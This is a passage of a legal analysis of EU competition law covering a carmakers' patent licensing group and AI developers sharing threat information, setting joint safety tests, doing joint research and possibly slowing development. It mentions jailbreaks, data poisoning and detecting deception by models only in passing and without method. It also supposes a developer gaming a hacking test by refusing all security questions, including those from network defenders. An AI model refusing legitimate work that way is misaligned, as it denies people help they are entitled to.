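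The second point partly answers the first, because an open group is a poor way to favour national companies. The Union's interest is also a legitimate factor in the interest test, though it is unclear from Ribera's remarks whether it also influenced the legal assessment. The German authority had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, and even Bird & Bird, which criticised its reasoning, described the authority as politically independent.

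In *The EU just blessed a car industry patent cartel*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Ike Brannon (2026) goes further, claiming that the group ultimately aims to become the only European buyer of these licences and so pay less for them. That is hard to reconcile with the letter, since a group limited to 15% of demand is far from being the only buyer, and patent owners can still deal with each carmaker separately. His concern would be more serious if car licences were a separate market. He also recommends patent pools as a better way to reduce negotiation costs.

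Defenders of negotiation groups often present them as a counterweight to patent pools. Kallay rejects the comparison because a pool combines patents that complement one another, while a negotiation group combines competitors. The distinction is sound but limited. A carmaker needs all the patents in a standard, so pooling them does not remove a choice between rival products. But carmakers compete to sell cars, and a negotiation group could give them an opportunity to coordinate.

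### The position of the US Department of Justice

Kallay had already criticised the letter in October 2025, when she answered a question at a conference by calling it "concerning and unusual", according to ip fray's *U.S. deputy antitrust chief* (2025). She complained that the Commission had given the department no meaningful notice and had at first published only a press release. She also said the letter seemed to lack a market definition, and she thought it was driven more by trade policy and support for a national champion. She referred the audience to a 2019 court filing in a dispute over music licences for radio stations, in which the department had explained why buyers' cartels are illegal.

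These were spoken answers reported by a news site that shares her view. The department's text of her March 2026 speech, *Fueling Innovation* (Kallay, 2026), does not mention the carmakers or negotiation groups, but she makes a related argument in it. She argues that owning a standard essential patent does not by itself give a company market power, especially if other standards compete or the owner has promised fair terms. If patent owners have little power, manufacturers have less need to form a group to balance it. The Horizontal Guidelines contain the same principle on market power, as she pointed out, so the disagreement is mainly about what manufacturers may do together.

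The department has also started an investigation. MLex (2026) reported that the department sent the four companies formal demands for information in late December 2025 and early 2026 because officials were concerned that the group might be collusive and violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. A spokesperson declined to comment. No finding or other outcome appears to be public.

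The Commission responded the same month. Linsey McCallum, a senior competition official, told a conference in Washington that "we know a buyers' cartel when we see it", and that she found it hard to equate joint purchasing with one. *German carmakers' cooperation on licensing backed by EU antitrust official* (Hirst, 2026) reports that she also praised the companies for asking authorities around the world for their views. To rebut the charge of favouritism, she noted that the Commission's largest cartel fines had been in the car sector. The European Commission dates its fines in the vehicle recycling cartel to 1 April 2025, just over three months before the letter.

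The fines are good evidence that the Commission does not routinely protect carmakers. But they are irrelevant to its critics' best argument, which is about how the Commission defined the market.

### From one letter to general guidelines

On 16 April 2026 the Commission replaced its 2014 guidelines on technology licensing. The new guidelines include a section on negotiation groups that applies in any industry, whether or not the members compete with one another. Groups it covers no longer need to consult the chapter on joint purchasing in the Horizontal Guidelines. The Commission does not cite the carmakers' letter in this section, and some of its rules differ from the letter's.

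| | 2025 letter | 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | General standards only | Any technology that members license |
| 15% of licensing demand | A condition | A level below which market power is unlikely in most cases |
| 15% of sales of the members' products | Not one of the four conditions | A second level that the group should also stay below |
| Talks with individual members | Owners can choose these instead | Owner and group can agree to suspend them during joint talks |
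| Commercially sensitive information | No exchange between members | Members can exchange what the joint talks objectively require |

The guidelines are more flexible in several ways. A group above 15% is not presumed unlawful, but it needs a detailed assessment, including of its operating rules and the strength of the patent owners. Once an owner has agreed to negotiate, members may tell each other what terms they would accept, if this is necessary and proportionate.

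The carmakers exceed the second 15% figure on some vehicle markets, so they could not rely on the guidelines' general reassurance and would need the detailed assessment. The letter is still valuable to them because it deals with their own plan and because the Commission's promise on fines applies only to applicants.

The Commission had proposed a formal safe harbour for negotiation groups, a set of conditions under which a group would be considered lawful, but Ashurst notes that it did not adopt one, so Brannon is wrong to write that the new guidelines contain one. The revised block exemption has been in force since 1 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements*. It applies only to agreements between two parties, so it does not cover the groups themselves, though it can cover the licence that each member eventually signs.

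The guidelines give some advice on how a group that restricts competition can still rely on Article 101(3). Lower negotiating costs and better-informed talks can count as benefits. Consumers are more likely to receive a share of the benefits if the group reduces a per-car royalty than if it obtains a one-off saving, because a carmaker that earns more on every sale has more reason to cut its price and sell more. A group would usually fail the test if it demanded that patent owners give outsiders no better terms, because it can save negotiating costs without that demand.

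For most practical purposes, the Commission's guidelines now let companies answer the carmakers' question for themselves. If makers of electricity meters wanted to negotiate jointly for 5G licences, they would probably fail the novelty test unless they could identify a point that the guidelines leave open. One such point might be whether to measure by value or by volume, if the two measures put them on different sides of 15%.

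Whether companies will form such groups is less certain. ip fray's *New EU Technology Transfer Guidelines take unclear positions on collective patent licensing* (2026) predicts that the guidelines will not bring the groups into wide use, and stresses that courts do not have to follow the guidelines. The same site's *German cartel clearance of Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group for SEPs won't matter* (2024) describes a simpler obstacle, which is that the carmakers' group will have no practical effect if patent owners decline to negotiate with it. The Commission cannot remove that obstacle without giving up the condition that negotiations are voluntary.

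## AI developers sharing information about threats and incidents

Frontier AI developers already tell one another about attacks on their models, and the Commission's published rules seem to allow most of this sharing. A request for a guidance letter on ordinary threat sharing would therefore probably fail the novelty test. A warning about a dangerous ability in a model that is not yet on the market is harder to assess, because rivals also learn what the developer plans to release. No guidance letter or EU judgment appears to cover either kind of sharing, so the general rules on information exchange apply.

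### What the developers share

AI developers share information about threats and incidents mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. They are mostly American companies, but they compete for customers in the EU, so Article 101 can apply to what they tell each other.

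According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind an attack and what technical traces it leaves
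- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, for example to improve safeguards or design safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, says members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things. It does not describe individual exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell how much members reveal about their unreleased models.

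The Frontier Model Forum now describes the last category more narrowly. In March 2025, its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* referred to "capability advances", which could include any improvement a rival might want to copy. The 2026 documents refer to abilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear whether the agreement itself changed.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a serious event, usually because the law requires it. A report that only the authority sees is not an exchange between competitors. But the Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and early warning signs, and competitors may take part in those channels.

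Some sharing also protects the developers' own business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the output of an existing one. According to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), the American companies fear that Chinese competitors are using it to imitate their chatbots, and they consider this a possible national security threat.

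### What makes an exchange unlawful

The main guidance is the information exchange chapter of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the Horizontal Guidelines. Information is commercially sensitive if a company facing real competition would need to protect it to keep its position, and knowing it is likely to influence what rivals do. Prices, costs, capacity, customers and plans to enter a market are typical examples. Non-confidential technical matters that concern a whole industry, including health and safety, are generally not sensitive.

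Suppose one of the two dairies discovers that a common cleaning agent leaves bacteria in its pipes. It can warn the other without revealing anything about its business. But if it discovers that its method for making a new cheese leaves bacteria in the trial batches, a useful warning may also reveal that the cheese exists.

An exchange of sensitive information restricts competition by object if it can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way the companies will change their conduct. Exchanges about future prices and quantities are the clearest cases. The Commission's list of past cases also includes exchanges about production capacity, commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The product characteristics example comes from the Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions.

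Companies can argue that an exchange helps competition. They have to demonstrate the benefit, link it specifically to the exchange, and show that it is large enough to raise a reasonable doubt about whether the exchange is sufficiently harmful. If they succeed, the exchange can only be a restriction by effect.

A company that only receives a competitor's sensitive information is also at risk. If it stays on the market, an authority can presume that it used the information, unless it openly objected or reported the disclosure. Article 101 still applies when a law or public authority merely encourages companies to share.

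An information exchange can harm companies left out of it even if it leads to no coordination. If the members of a group hold most of the market and share information that everyone needs to compete, outsiders may fall behind. A small developer that learns of a widespread jailbreak months after the Forum's members do will be selling a less secure product. The Commission suggests fair and transparent conditions of access as a remedy. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI developers, which would reduce this risk.

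### The Portuguese banks ruling

In 2019 Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging information every month for more than ten years. The banks told one another how much they had lent in the previous month and how they planned to change their credit spreads, the margin between what a bank pays for money and what it charges borrowers. The authority did not allege any agreement on prices or customers, so the central question was whether the exchange alone could be a restriction by object.

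*The ECJ is Not Banking on Credit Institutions* (Guyon and Klein, 2024) reports that in July 2024 the Court of Justice held, for the first time in a case of this kind, that an exchange of information between competitors can by itself be a restriction of competition by object. According to the Court's press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024), this applies when the information is both confidential and strategic. Information is confidential if companies on the market do not already know it, and strategic if it may reveal, once combined with what is already known, how a participant intends to compete. The Court left the Portuguese court to decide whether the banks' exchange met this standard, but indicated that it could.

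The second definition matters for AI developers because it can cover facts that are harmless individually but revealing together. Wolters Kluwer's *Standalone Information Exchange* explains that the Court thought last month's lending volumes were unlikely to reveal a bank's intentions on their own, but could do so when combined with other data. Similarly, a test result from a half-trained model may reveal little by itself, but a rival could combine it with public news about the developer's computing capacity to work out when the model will be ready.

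The Court also rejected several defences. A single contact can be enough, and there is no need to prove that a bank changed its prices afterwards. The banks argued that they were benchmarking, or comparing their performance to improve it. The Court accepted that companies may have good reason to compare their best management or production methods, but not to disclose confidential plans. Under that distinction, a developer that explains how it blocks an attack is in a stronger position than one that describes what its next model will do.

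Noerr's *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* criticises the judgment for lacking clear criteria, because courts must decide case by case whether information is strategic. This makes the definition harder to apply in a new industry, although a broad test can still be clear.

### How well the usual safeguards work

The Commission recommends several ways to make an exchange safer, and they work better for some AI information than for others.

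Combining figures from many companies hides which company supplied each one, as in the 2020 medicines project. The Forum could report how many attacks its members had seen in a month without naming any member. Aggregation gives less protection when the group is very small, and it doesn't work for sharing information about a jailbreak, because the recipient needs the details to block it.

Sharing older information is also less risky. In past cases the Commission treated company-specific data more than a year old as historical, but it has no fixed limit, and the cutoff depends on how long companies in the industry rely on such data. Other developers can still learn from an account of last year's incident, but a warning about an attack under way has to reach them quickly.

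The Forum might be able to act as a neutral intermediary, which the Commission calls a trustee, if its staff were sufficiently independent of its members. The Forum's public documents mention legal and technical arrangements for complying with competition law but do not describe them in detail.

Access can also be limited to a clean team whose members have no part in commercial operations. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* notes that such teams are widely used. The arrangement suits security staff who investigate attacks, but it works less well if the people who need a warning are the engineers building the next model. The Forum's restrictions on use help, but engineers who have learned a rival's plans will still know them after the safety work ends.

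### Four kinds of information

The published rules are clearer about some items than others. The table assumes that a developer shares each item privately with its competitors.

| Information | Likely assessment | Clear answer in existing guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak pattern | Rarely commercially sensitive | Yes, sharing is generally acceptable |
| A released model's safety evaluation result | Usually low risk, depending on detail | Mostly |
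| A dangerous ability of an unreleased model | A safety warning that may reveal a future product | No, if the two cannot be separated |
| A planned release date | Sensitive information about future conduct | Yes, sharing carries a serious risk |

The closest precedent for sharing information about jailbreaks is an example about counterfeit goods in the European Commission's guidelines. A brand owner asks social media platforms to pass on a counterfeiter's name, address and internet address to other platforms. The Commission sees no restriction by object and considers the information unlikely to be commercially sensitive. A developer that describes an attack, or the technical traces of the attacker, to other developers does much the same. It should remove anything about its customers or unreleased features that the other developers do not need in order to block the attack.

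Distillation fits that example less well. Selling counterfeits is illegal, whereas Bloomberg described the distillation attempts as violations of the companies' terms of service. The suspected copiers are also competitors. Sharing the signs of an attempt is probably still defensible, but each developer should decide for itself whether to close an account. If the companies jointly chose whom to cut off, they would be coordinating how they treat customers, and the rules on information exchange would not be enough to assess the arrangement.

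Competitors can test a released model themselves, but its evaluation results are not always public in the legal sense, because information that is too costly for others to collect does not count as public. A specialised test of a model's knowledge of pathogens might be that costly. Even so, a single safety result is unlikely to reveal much about a developer's future strategy. Regular, detailed results from models still in training would be riskier to share, because they could show how quickly each developer was improving.

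Competitors who learn a developer's planned release date know when they will face a new product, and they may delay or hurry their own in response. A developer that wants to give others time to prepare for new kinds of cyberattack can usually describe the danger without giving the date. Once the date is final, the developer can also announce it publicly, since customers can then use the information too. Agreeing with competitors on release dates would go beyond an exchange of information.

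### Warnings about unreleased models

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model can give usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and that the ability came from a training method its rivals are likely to try. The rivals need to know which ability to test for and perhaps which method produced it, but not the model's name, price, general performance or release date. Even a carefully edited warning may reveal that someone has a model with advanced biological skills, and such a model could also be a valuable product for drug companies.

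The argument against novelty is that the guidelines already explain how to handle such a warning. The developer removes unnecessary information and sends the rest through a trustee. In an example modelled closely on the 2020 medicines project, the Commission accepts that competitors may exchange additional sensitive information if it is indispensable to their aim and they follow similar safeguards. On this view, the legal rule is already clear, and the only open question is the factual one of how much detail a useful warning requires.

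The argument for novelty begins with the small number of leading developers. The Commission warns that in a very tight and stable oligopoly, companies may only need to know that someone has deviated from a cartel, without knowing who. An anonymous warning from one of six developers could be similarly revealing. But the Commission's example concerns companies enforcing a cartel in a stable market, and frontier AI is not obviously stable. A developer that learns it is behind may work faster, which would increase competition. The Court's reasoning in the banks case nevertheless suggests that removing uncertainty can be enough to break competition law, whether or not rivals then behave alike. The guidelines do not explain how to apply that principle to a warning that might make competitors work faster.

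It is also uncertain how to count the benefit. Most of the Commission's examples of useful exchanges concern lower costs, more reliable supply or better information for buyers. Preventing a biological attack would mainly benefit people who are not the developers' customers. A developer could argue that a model that is harder to misuse is a better product, and the counterfeiting example suggests the Commission would be receptive. But the chapter does not explain whether protecting the wider public can create the reasonable doubt needed to avoid a finding of restriction by object.

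The same issue has come up in the United States in a discussion of agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to letting authorities offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. Most contributors opposed a special exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the authorities.

In a recital to the December 2022 NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Information sharing (Art. 29-30)*, EU lawmakers wrote that uncertainty about competition rules seemed to have inhibited companies from sharing threat intelligence in the absence of EU guidance. The Commission adopted the Horizontal Guidelines six months later, which weakens the recital as evidence that the question is novel. The Forum still listed legal ambiguity as an obstacle in May 2026, but it did not specify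 competition law.

A broad request to approve the Forum's agreement would probably fail the novelty test in point 7(a), because the European Commission has already published enough guidance on most of what the agreement covers. A narrower request would have a reasonable chance. It would ask whether competitors may warn each other about a dangerous ability before release when removing every clue about a future product would make the warning useless. The applicants would need to show that this happens in practice, ideally with a real warning that an intermediary had tried and failed to edit safely.

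## AI developers agreeing on safety tests and joint research

Frontier AI developers can generally publish a common safety test and invite others to use it without restricting competition, but the legal answer changes if they promise each other not to release a model that fails. Joint research on safety methods is also often lawful. A block exemption covers part of it, although the largest developers may exceed the exemption's market-share limit. There appears to be no guidance letter or EU judgment on either arrangement.

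### What the developers are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

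The companies modelled the new body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. FINRA's rules bind its members. As of late September 2026, the companies had not set out the new body's enforcement powers, so it was unclear whether its standards would also be binding. Whether they are binding matters a great deal under EU competition law.

Less is known about joint research. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic that had been active for several weeks. It is unclear whether the partnerships include research projects or only talks about standards.

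### The rules on standards

A common safety test is a standard, since it sets a level of quality that products can meet. In the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission accepts that quality and safety standards can improve products and help customers choose. It also sees three main ways standards can do harm: competitors may use standard-setting meetings to exchange sensitive information, the standard may shut out a better technology, or some companies may be unable to use the standard.

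A standard generally does not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

- **Open participation.** All competitors in the markets affected can take part in choosing the standard, and the body allocates votes by objective and non-discriminatory rules.
- **A transparent procedure.** Outsiders can find out in good time about planned, current and finished work.
- **No duty to comply.** Companies remain free to sell products that do not meet the standard.
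- **Fair access.** Anyone can obtain the specification, and any patents needed to apply it, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Free access also qualifies.

A standard that does not meet one of these conditions is not presumed unlawful, but the companies then have to assess its effects. Harmful effects are most unlikely if several voluntary standards compete. AI safety may develop competing standards. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). These guidelines would count as competition only if developers could realistically choose them instead of the new body's tests.

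The Commission also accepts that the founders of a standards body may work alone if this is temporary and meant to speed up the work, provided all competitors can get involved at the major milestones. Three companies could therefore draft the first version of a test by themselves, but they would run a greater risk if they adopted the final version before anyone else had a say.

### Does AI safety count as sustainability?

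The Commission has separate rules for sustainability standards, and they are more generous on one important point. Companies that adopt such a standard can bind themselves to follow it. The European Commission considers a sustainability standard unlikely to have appreciable negative effects if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The procedure is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
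2. Companies that stay outside have no direct or indirect obligation to comply.
3. Participants remain free to apply a higher standard.
4. They exchange only the sensitive information that the standard objectively requires.
5. Outsiders have effective and non-discriminatory access to the result and can adopt the standard later.
6. Either the standard does not lead to a significant price increase or loss of quality, or the participants' combined share is no more than 20% of any market affected.

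Lawyers call this a soft safe harbour, because the Commission and national authorities can still intervene if a standard turns out to restrict competition.

Whether AI developers can use it depends on the definition of sustainability. The Commission starts from society's ability to use today's resources "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The definition covers economic, environmental and social development. The Commission's expressly open list of examples includes lower emissions, respect for human rights, animal welfare and "resilient infrastructure and innovation".

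A test that reduces the risk of attacks on power grids or hospitals fits the words "resilient infrastructure" fairly well. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is even more closely linked to the needs of future generations. But the definition is about how society uses resources, and none of its examples concerns dangerous technology. If preventing any serious harm were enough, makers of car brakes and smoke alarms could claim the same treatment, yet the Commission covers product safety in the ordinary chapter on standards. Perhaps only some AI safety tests qualify. A test of whether a chatbot insults its users, for example, would have a weak claim.

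If both chapters apply and conflict, companies can normally rely on the more favourable one. For sustainability standards, the Commission tells companies to use the sustainability rules, with the ordinary chapter as background.

### From a voluntary benchmark to a condition for release

Suppose four developers together account for 70% of sales of general-purpose AI models in the EU. They design a test of 100 hacking tasks, and a model passes if it completes fewer than five. Whether their cooperation complies with EU competition law depends on what they agree to do with the result.

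| What the four developers agree | Likely assessment |
|---|---|
| To publish the test for anyone to use | Generally no restriction, if participation was open and the procedure transparent |
| Not to release a model that fails | Individual assessment, with a risk of a restriction by object |
| Not to make models safer than the pass mark requires | Restriction by object |
| To press cloud companies not to offer models that fail | Restriction by object |

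Under the voluntary version, each developer can ignore the test, use another one or release a model that failed. A developer can also decide on its own never to release such a model and tell its customers so. Article 101 does not apply to a genuinely independent decision, and the four developers may get much of the safety benefit this way.

The answer changes if the developers promise each other to release only models that pass the tests. In its ordinary chapter on standards, the Commission writes that binding members to make only compliant products significantly increases the risk of harm and can, in certain circumstances, be a restriction by object. In one of its examples, electronics makers develop a successor to the DVD. Their standard is unlikely to restrict competition if they remain free to make other products, but it probably does if they agree to make nothing else. The example involves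 a choice between formats, whereas a hacking test excludes only models that do something dangerous. This difference helps the developers, but Article 101 still applies to their promise.

Under the sustainability rules, the promise would not by itself be a problem. But the four have 70% of sales, far above the 20% limit, so they would have to show that the test causes no significant price increase or loss of quality. High coverage does not rule this out. In one of the Commission's examples, a label for clothing from factories that pay minimum wages covers 85% of clothing sold in the EU, and the participants promise to sell only labelled clothing. Estimates of the label's effect on prices range from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 0.8%, and the Commission finds no appreciable effect on competition.

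For AI models, quality is likely to matter more than price. A developer might pass the hacking test by making its model refuse every question about computer security, including those from people who defend networks. The developers would need to measure how often their models refuse legitimate questions like these.

The Commission does not treat an agreement that limits the participants' output as a sustainability standard. Keeping a failed model off the market until its developer fixes it looks like a limit on output. But the clothing label also keeps products out of the shops, and the Commission mentions agreements to phase out coal and plastics as possible sustainability standards. It is therefore unclear when a standard becomes a limit on output. A test that developers can pass after two weeks of extra work would probably still count as a standard, but one that no advanced model could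 pass for a year would come close to an agreed delay.

The last two agreements in the table are much easier to classify. Five car manufacturers met to develop exhaust-cleaning technology and also agreed not to make it more effective than the law required. The Commission punished this in 2021 as a restriction of technical development. AI developers that agreed not to exceed the pass mark on a safety test would be doing something similar. Pressuring companies outside the agreement not to market non-compliant products is also a restriction by object, even if the standard is sensible.

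### Could the exemption save a binding test?

If the promise restricts competition, the developers need the exception in Article 101(3). Their best argument is probably that a developer that holds back a dangerous model on its own loses customers to one that does not. In its ordinary chapter on standards, the Commission writes that making a standard binding on an industry is in principle not indispensable. It is more open to such arguments for sustainability agreements, and accepts that one may be necessary at first if competitors would otherwise profit from one company's investment. The AI developers' problem is related but different, because a careful developer loses sales even if no one copies its work.

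The developers must also show that their own customers benefit enough to make up for any harm. The Commission counts benefits to wider society, which it calls "collective benefits", only to the extent that they reach consumers in the market concerned. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, but someone in Europe who buys a shirt made from sustainable cotton gains little from cleaner water where the cotton grew.

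Protection against hacking resembles the fuel example, because people who use AI models also depend on banks and hospitals that hackers attack. The developers would still have to provide evidence of the benefit, preferably with an estimate of its size. Such evidence is hard to provide for an attack that has not happened. When the Commission adopted the guidelines in 2023, it noted that there was little experience with measuring collective benefits.

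If a small group of developers with a fifth of the market agrees on a safety test, the agreement may easily satisfy competition law but prevent very few attacks, because attackers could use other developers' models. The Commission makes a similar observation about washing machines, where customers can simply buy from the other eight makers if only two of ten give up their polluting models.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

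Open-weight developers publish the numerical values that make up a model, so that anyone can download and run it. They cannot close a user's account or monitor what someone does with the model on a private computer. If a common test gives points for monitoring users, an open-weight model may fail even if it contains no dangerous knowledge.

One of the Commission's examples resembles an agreement among AI developers on safety tests. A standards body sets safety standards with most of the industry and, without objective justification, writes them so that a newcomer's equally good product cannot comply. The Commission considers this likely to restrict competition and unlikely to qualify for the exemption. AI developers can reduce the risk by testing what a model can do and letting each company choose its own safeguards.

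Developers who agree on safety tests might have a good reason to treat open-weight models differently. Users can sometimes remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot take it back. A test of how well safeguards survive tampering could therefore be objectively justified, even if open-weight developers find it harder to pass. The developers who agree on the test should be able to show that it measures a real danger and that they did not choose it to suit their own products.

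Cost can also exclude smaller companies. An outside audit costing €500,000 takes 0.05% of the revenue of a developer with sales of €1 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one with sales of €5 million. The problem is worse if companies must use auditors approved by the standards body. The Commission is wary of giving one organisation the exclusive right to test compliance, but accepts it for a limited period, for instance to recover high start-up costs, if the fee is reasonable and proportionate to the cost of testing. In a 1995 decision on Dutch crane hire, it suggested that a certification system might be harmless if it was completely open, independent and transparent and accepted equivalent guarantees from other systems.

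The planned authority already raises these concerns. Its founders do not expect to include Meta and many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report. The standards could cover these developers' models later if the models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry and little role for open-model developers in writing the standards. The founders had not yet settled the membership rules, so they could still meet the condition of open participation.

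American experts disagree about how far to trust a standards organisation with AI safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought that such an organisation could address safety concerns within existing antitrust law. Another pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them on safety grounds.

### What the AI Act already requires

EU law already obliges developers to do some of what they might agree on. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU left them unchanged when it simplified other parts of the Act in 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers must:

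- carry out and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, following standardised protocols
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter requires each company that signs to set and justify its own levels of acceptable risk, so the code sets no common threshold.

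Article 55 already requires the developers it covers to test their models, so an agreement that merely promises testing takes away little of their freedom. The developers could hardly defend a real restriction as necessary for compliance, however. The European Commission reasons that if the law requires each company to meet a sustainability duty individually, an agreement is not indispensable for meeting it.

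It makes two exceptions. Companies may still need an agreement to reach a substantially higher standard than the law sets, or to meet the legal standard faster or at lower cost, if the law leaves room for that. A shared set of hacking tasks fits the second exception, because four developers would not each have to pay for their own. A common pass mark might fit the first, but only if it is clearly stricter than what the AI Office already expects of each company.

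The developers also cannot claim that the AI Act forced them to cooperate. Companies escape liability under Article 101 if a public authority required their agreement, but Article 55 of the Act requires developers to test their models and does not require them to agree with competitors on which ones to release.

### The block exemption for joint research

Companies that do research together may not need to analyse Article 101. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts research and development agreements that meet certain conditions, and is valid until 30 June 2035, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023). The regulation's definition of research is broad enough for most safety work, since it includes theoretical analysis, experiments and technical testing. The companies can use a joint team, hire a third party or divide the work among themselves.

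The main conditions are these:

- Every participant has full access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use.
- If the participants will use the results separately, each can also obtain any existing know-how of the others that it needs for this. They may charge for it, but not so much that they effectively block access.
- Participants that compete on a product which the results could improve or replace have a combined market share of no more than 25% when they sign.
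- The agreement contains no hardcore restriction. Participants may not, for example, fix prices, or stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields or from continuing in the same field once the project is over.

Two smaller developers with a combined 12% of sales could use the exemption for a joint filter that blocks harmful answers in their existing chatbots, but the four developers with 70% could not, because their share exceeds the limit. Exceeding the limit does not make a project unlawful. The Commission gives the example of two makers of a vehicle component, with a combined share of 35%, that merge their research on a cleaner version. It thinks an appreciable restriction of competition is unlikely, because three other strong manufacturers regularly bring out new versions and the two will go on selling separately. Four developers with 70% would have a harder case, but joint research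 rarely restricts competition if each participant uses the results independently, unless it reduces competition in innovation.

The market-share limit does not apply to research that would create an entirely new demand, or to early work not yet closely related to a particular product. Much safety research is early work of this kind. For instance, a study of how models store knowledge might one day help with testing, filtering or training. If such a study is basic research, meaning work done mainly to understand how something works, it generally does not restrict competition and so does not need the exemption.

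The Commission can withdraw the exemption when too few companies are working on the same problem. In another of its examples, two companies have each built a prototype of a new electronic component and expect to start selling it in about 18 months. No one else is developing anything similar. The two companies decide to finish one prototype together, which would take less than a year, and abandon the other. The exemption covers them at first, but the Commission would probably withdraw it because customers would get the component only a few months sooner and would lose a competing product.

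If only two AI developers had promising methods for detecting deception by a model, merging their projects might leave only one method, with no other to reveal its mistakes. The developers could avoid this by sharing data and test results while each continued to develop its own method.

A technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, so participants may want to agree to use the results only for safety. But the exemption requires full access to the results for commercial use, and it does not allow any limit on further research. Companies can still restrict commercial use by dividing up territories, customers or fields of use, and universities can agree to use the results only for research. A rule that no participant may use the results to build a better product does not clearly fit either exception, so a project with such a rule may need an individual assessment,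 even if the participants are small.

### Applying the novelty test

A question about a voluntary safety test would almost certainly not be novel enough for a guidance letter, because the four conditions for standards already cover it. A developer that is unsure whether its procedure is open enough can check by comparing its own rules with the guidelines.

An agreement that makes passing a safety test a binding condition for release has a better chance of getting a guidance letter. The developers could ask whether preventing the misuse of AI is a sustainability objective, and whether a pass mark that keeps failed models off the market is a limit on output. Both are questions of law that more facts about the market would not settle. The guidelines already have a chapter on sustainability agreements, but as with APM Terminals, that need not defeat the request. The Commission also commits in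 the guidelines to giving informal guidance on novel questions about such agreements.

The Commission could reply that it has already answered the question by saying that binding standards are risky and in principle not indispensable. An answer can be clear enough to defeat a request under the Commission's 2022 notice even if developers dislike it. Developers would therefore do well to focus on the sustainability rules, where the text can be read two ways, and to explain why a voluntary test would not be enough.

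Most joint research would not qualify for a guidance letter because the block exemption and the guidelines already cover it in detail. A general declaration that developers will work together on safety has an even weaker case. In one of the Commission's examples, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum on a common research agenda. The Commission finds no restriction of competition because the memorandum does not yet cover any specific project.

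The clause limiting the use of results to safety is the most promising subject for a guidance request about joint research. The guidelines explain why participants should normally be free to use what they discover, but do not discuss results that could be dangerous if used in the wrong product. Developers could ask the Commission whether the clause restricts competition at all if each of them can still pursue the same commercial idea through its own research.

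## AI developers agreeing to slow or pause development

Frontier AI developers who agreed with one another to slow down would probably be restricting competition under Article 101, even if their only aim was to prevent a disaster. The treaty lists limits on production and technical development among its examples of prohibited conduct, and the Court of Justice has held that a legitimate aim does not take such an agreement outside the prohibition. The developers' best defence would be the exemption in Article 101(3), but it is unclear how a lower risk of catastrophe would count under it. There appears to be no EU judgment, decision or guidance letter on an agreed slowdown in AI.

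### The proposals of September 2026

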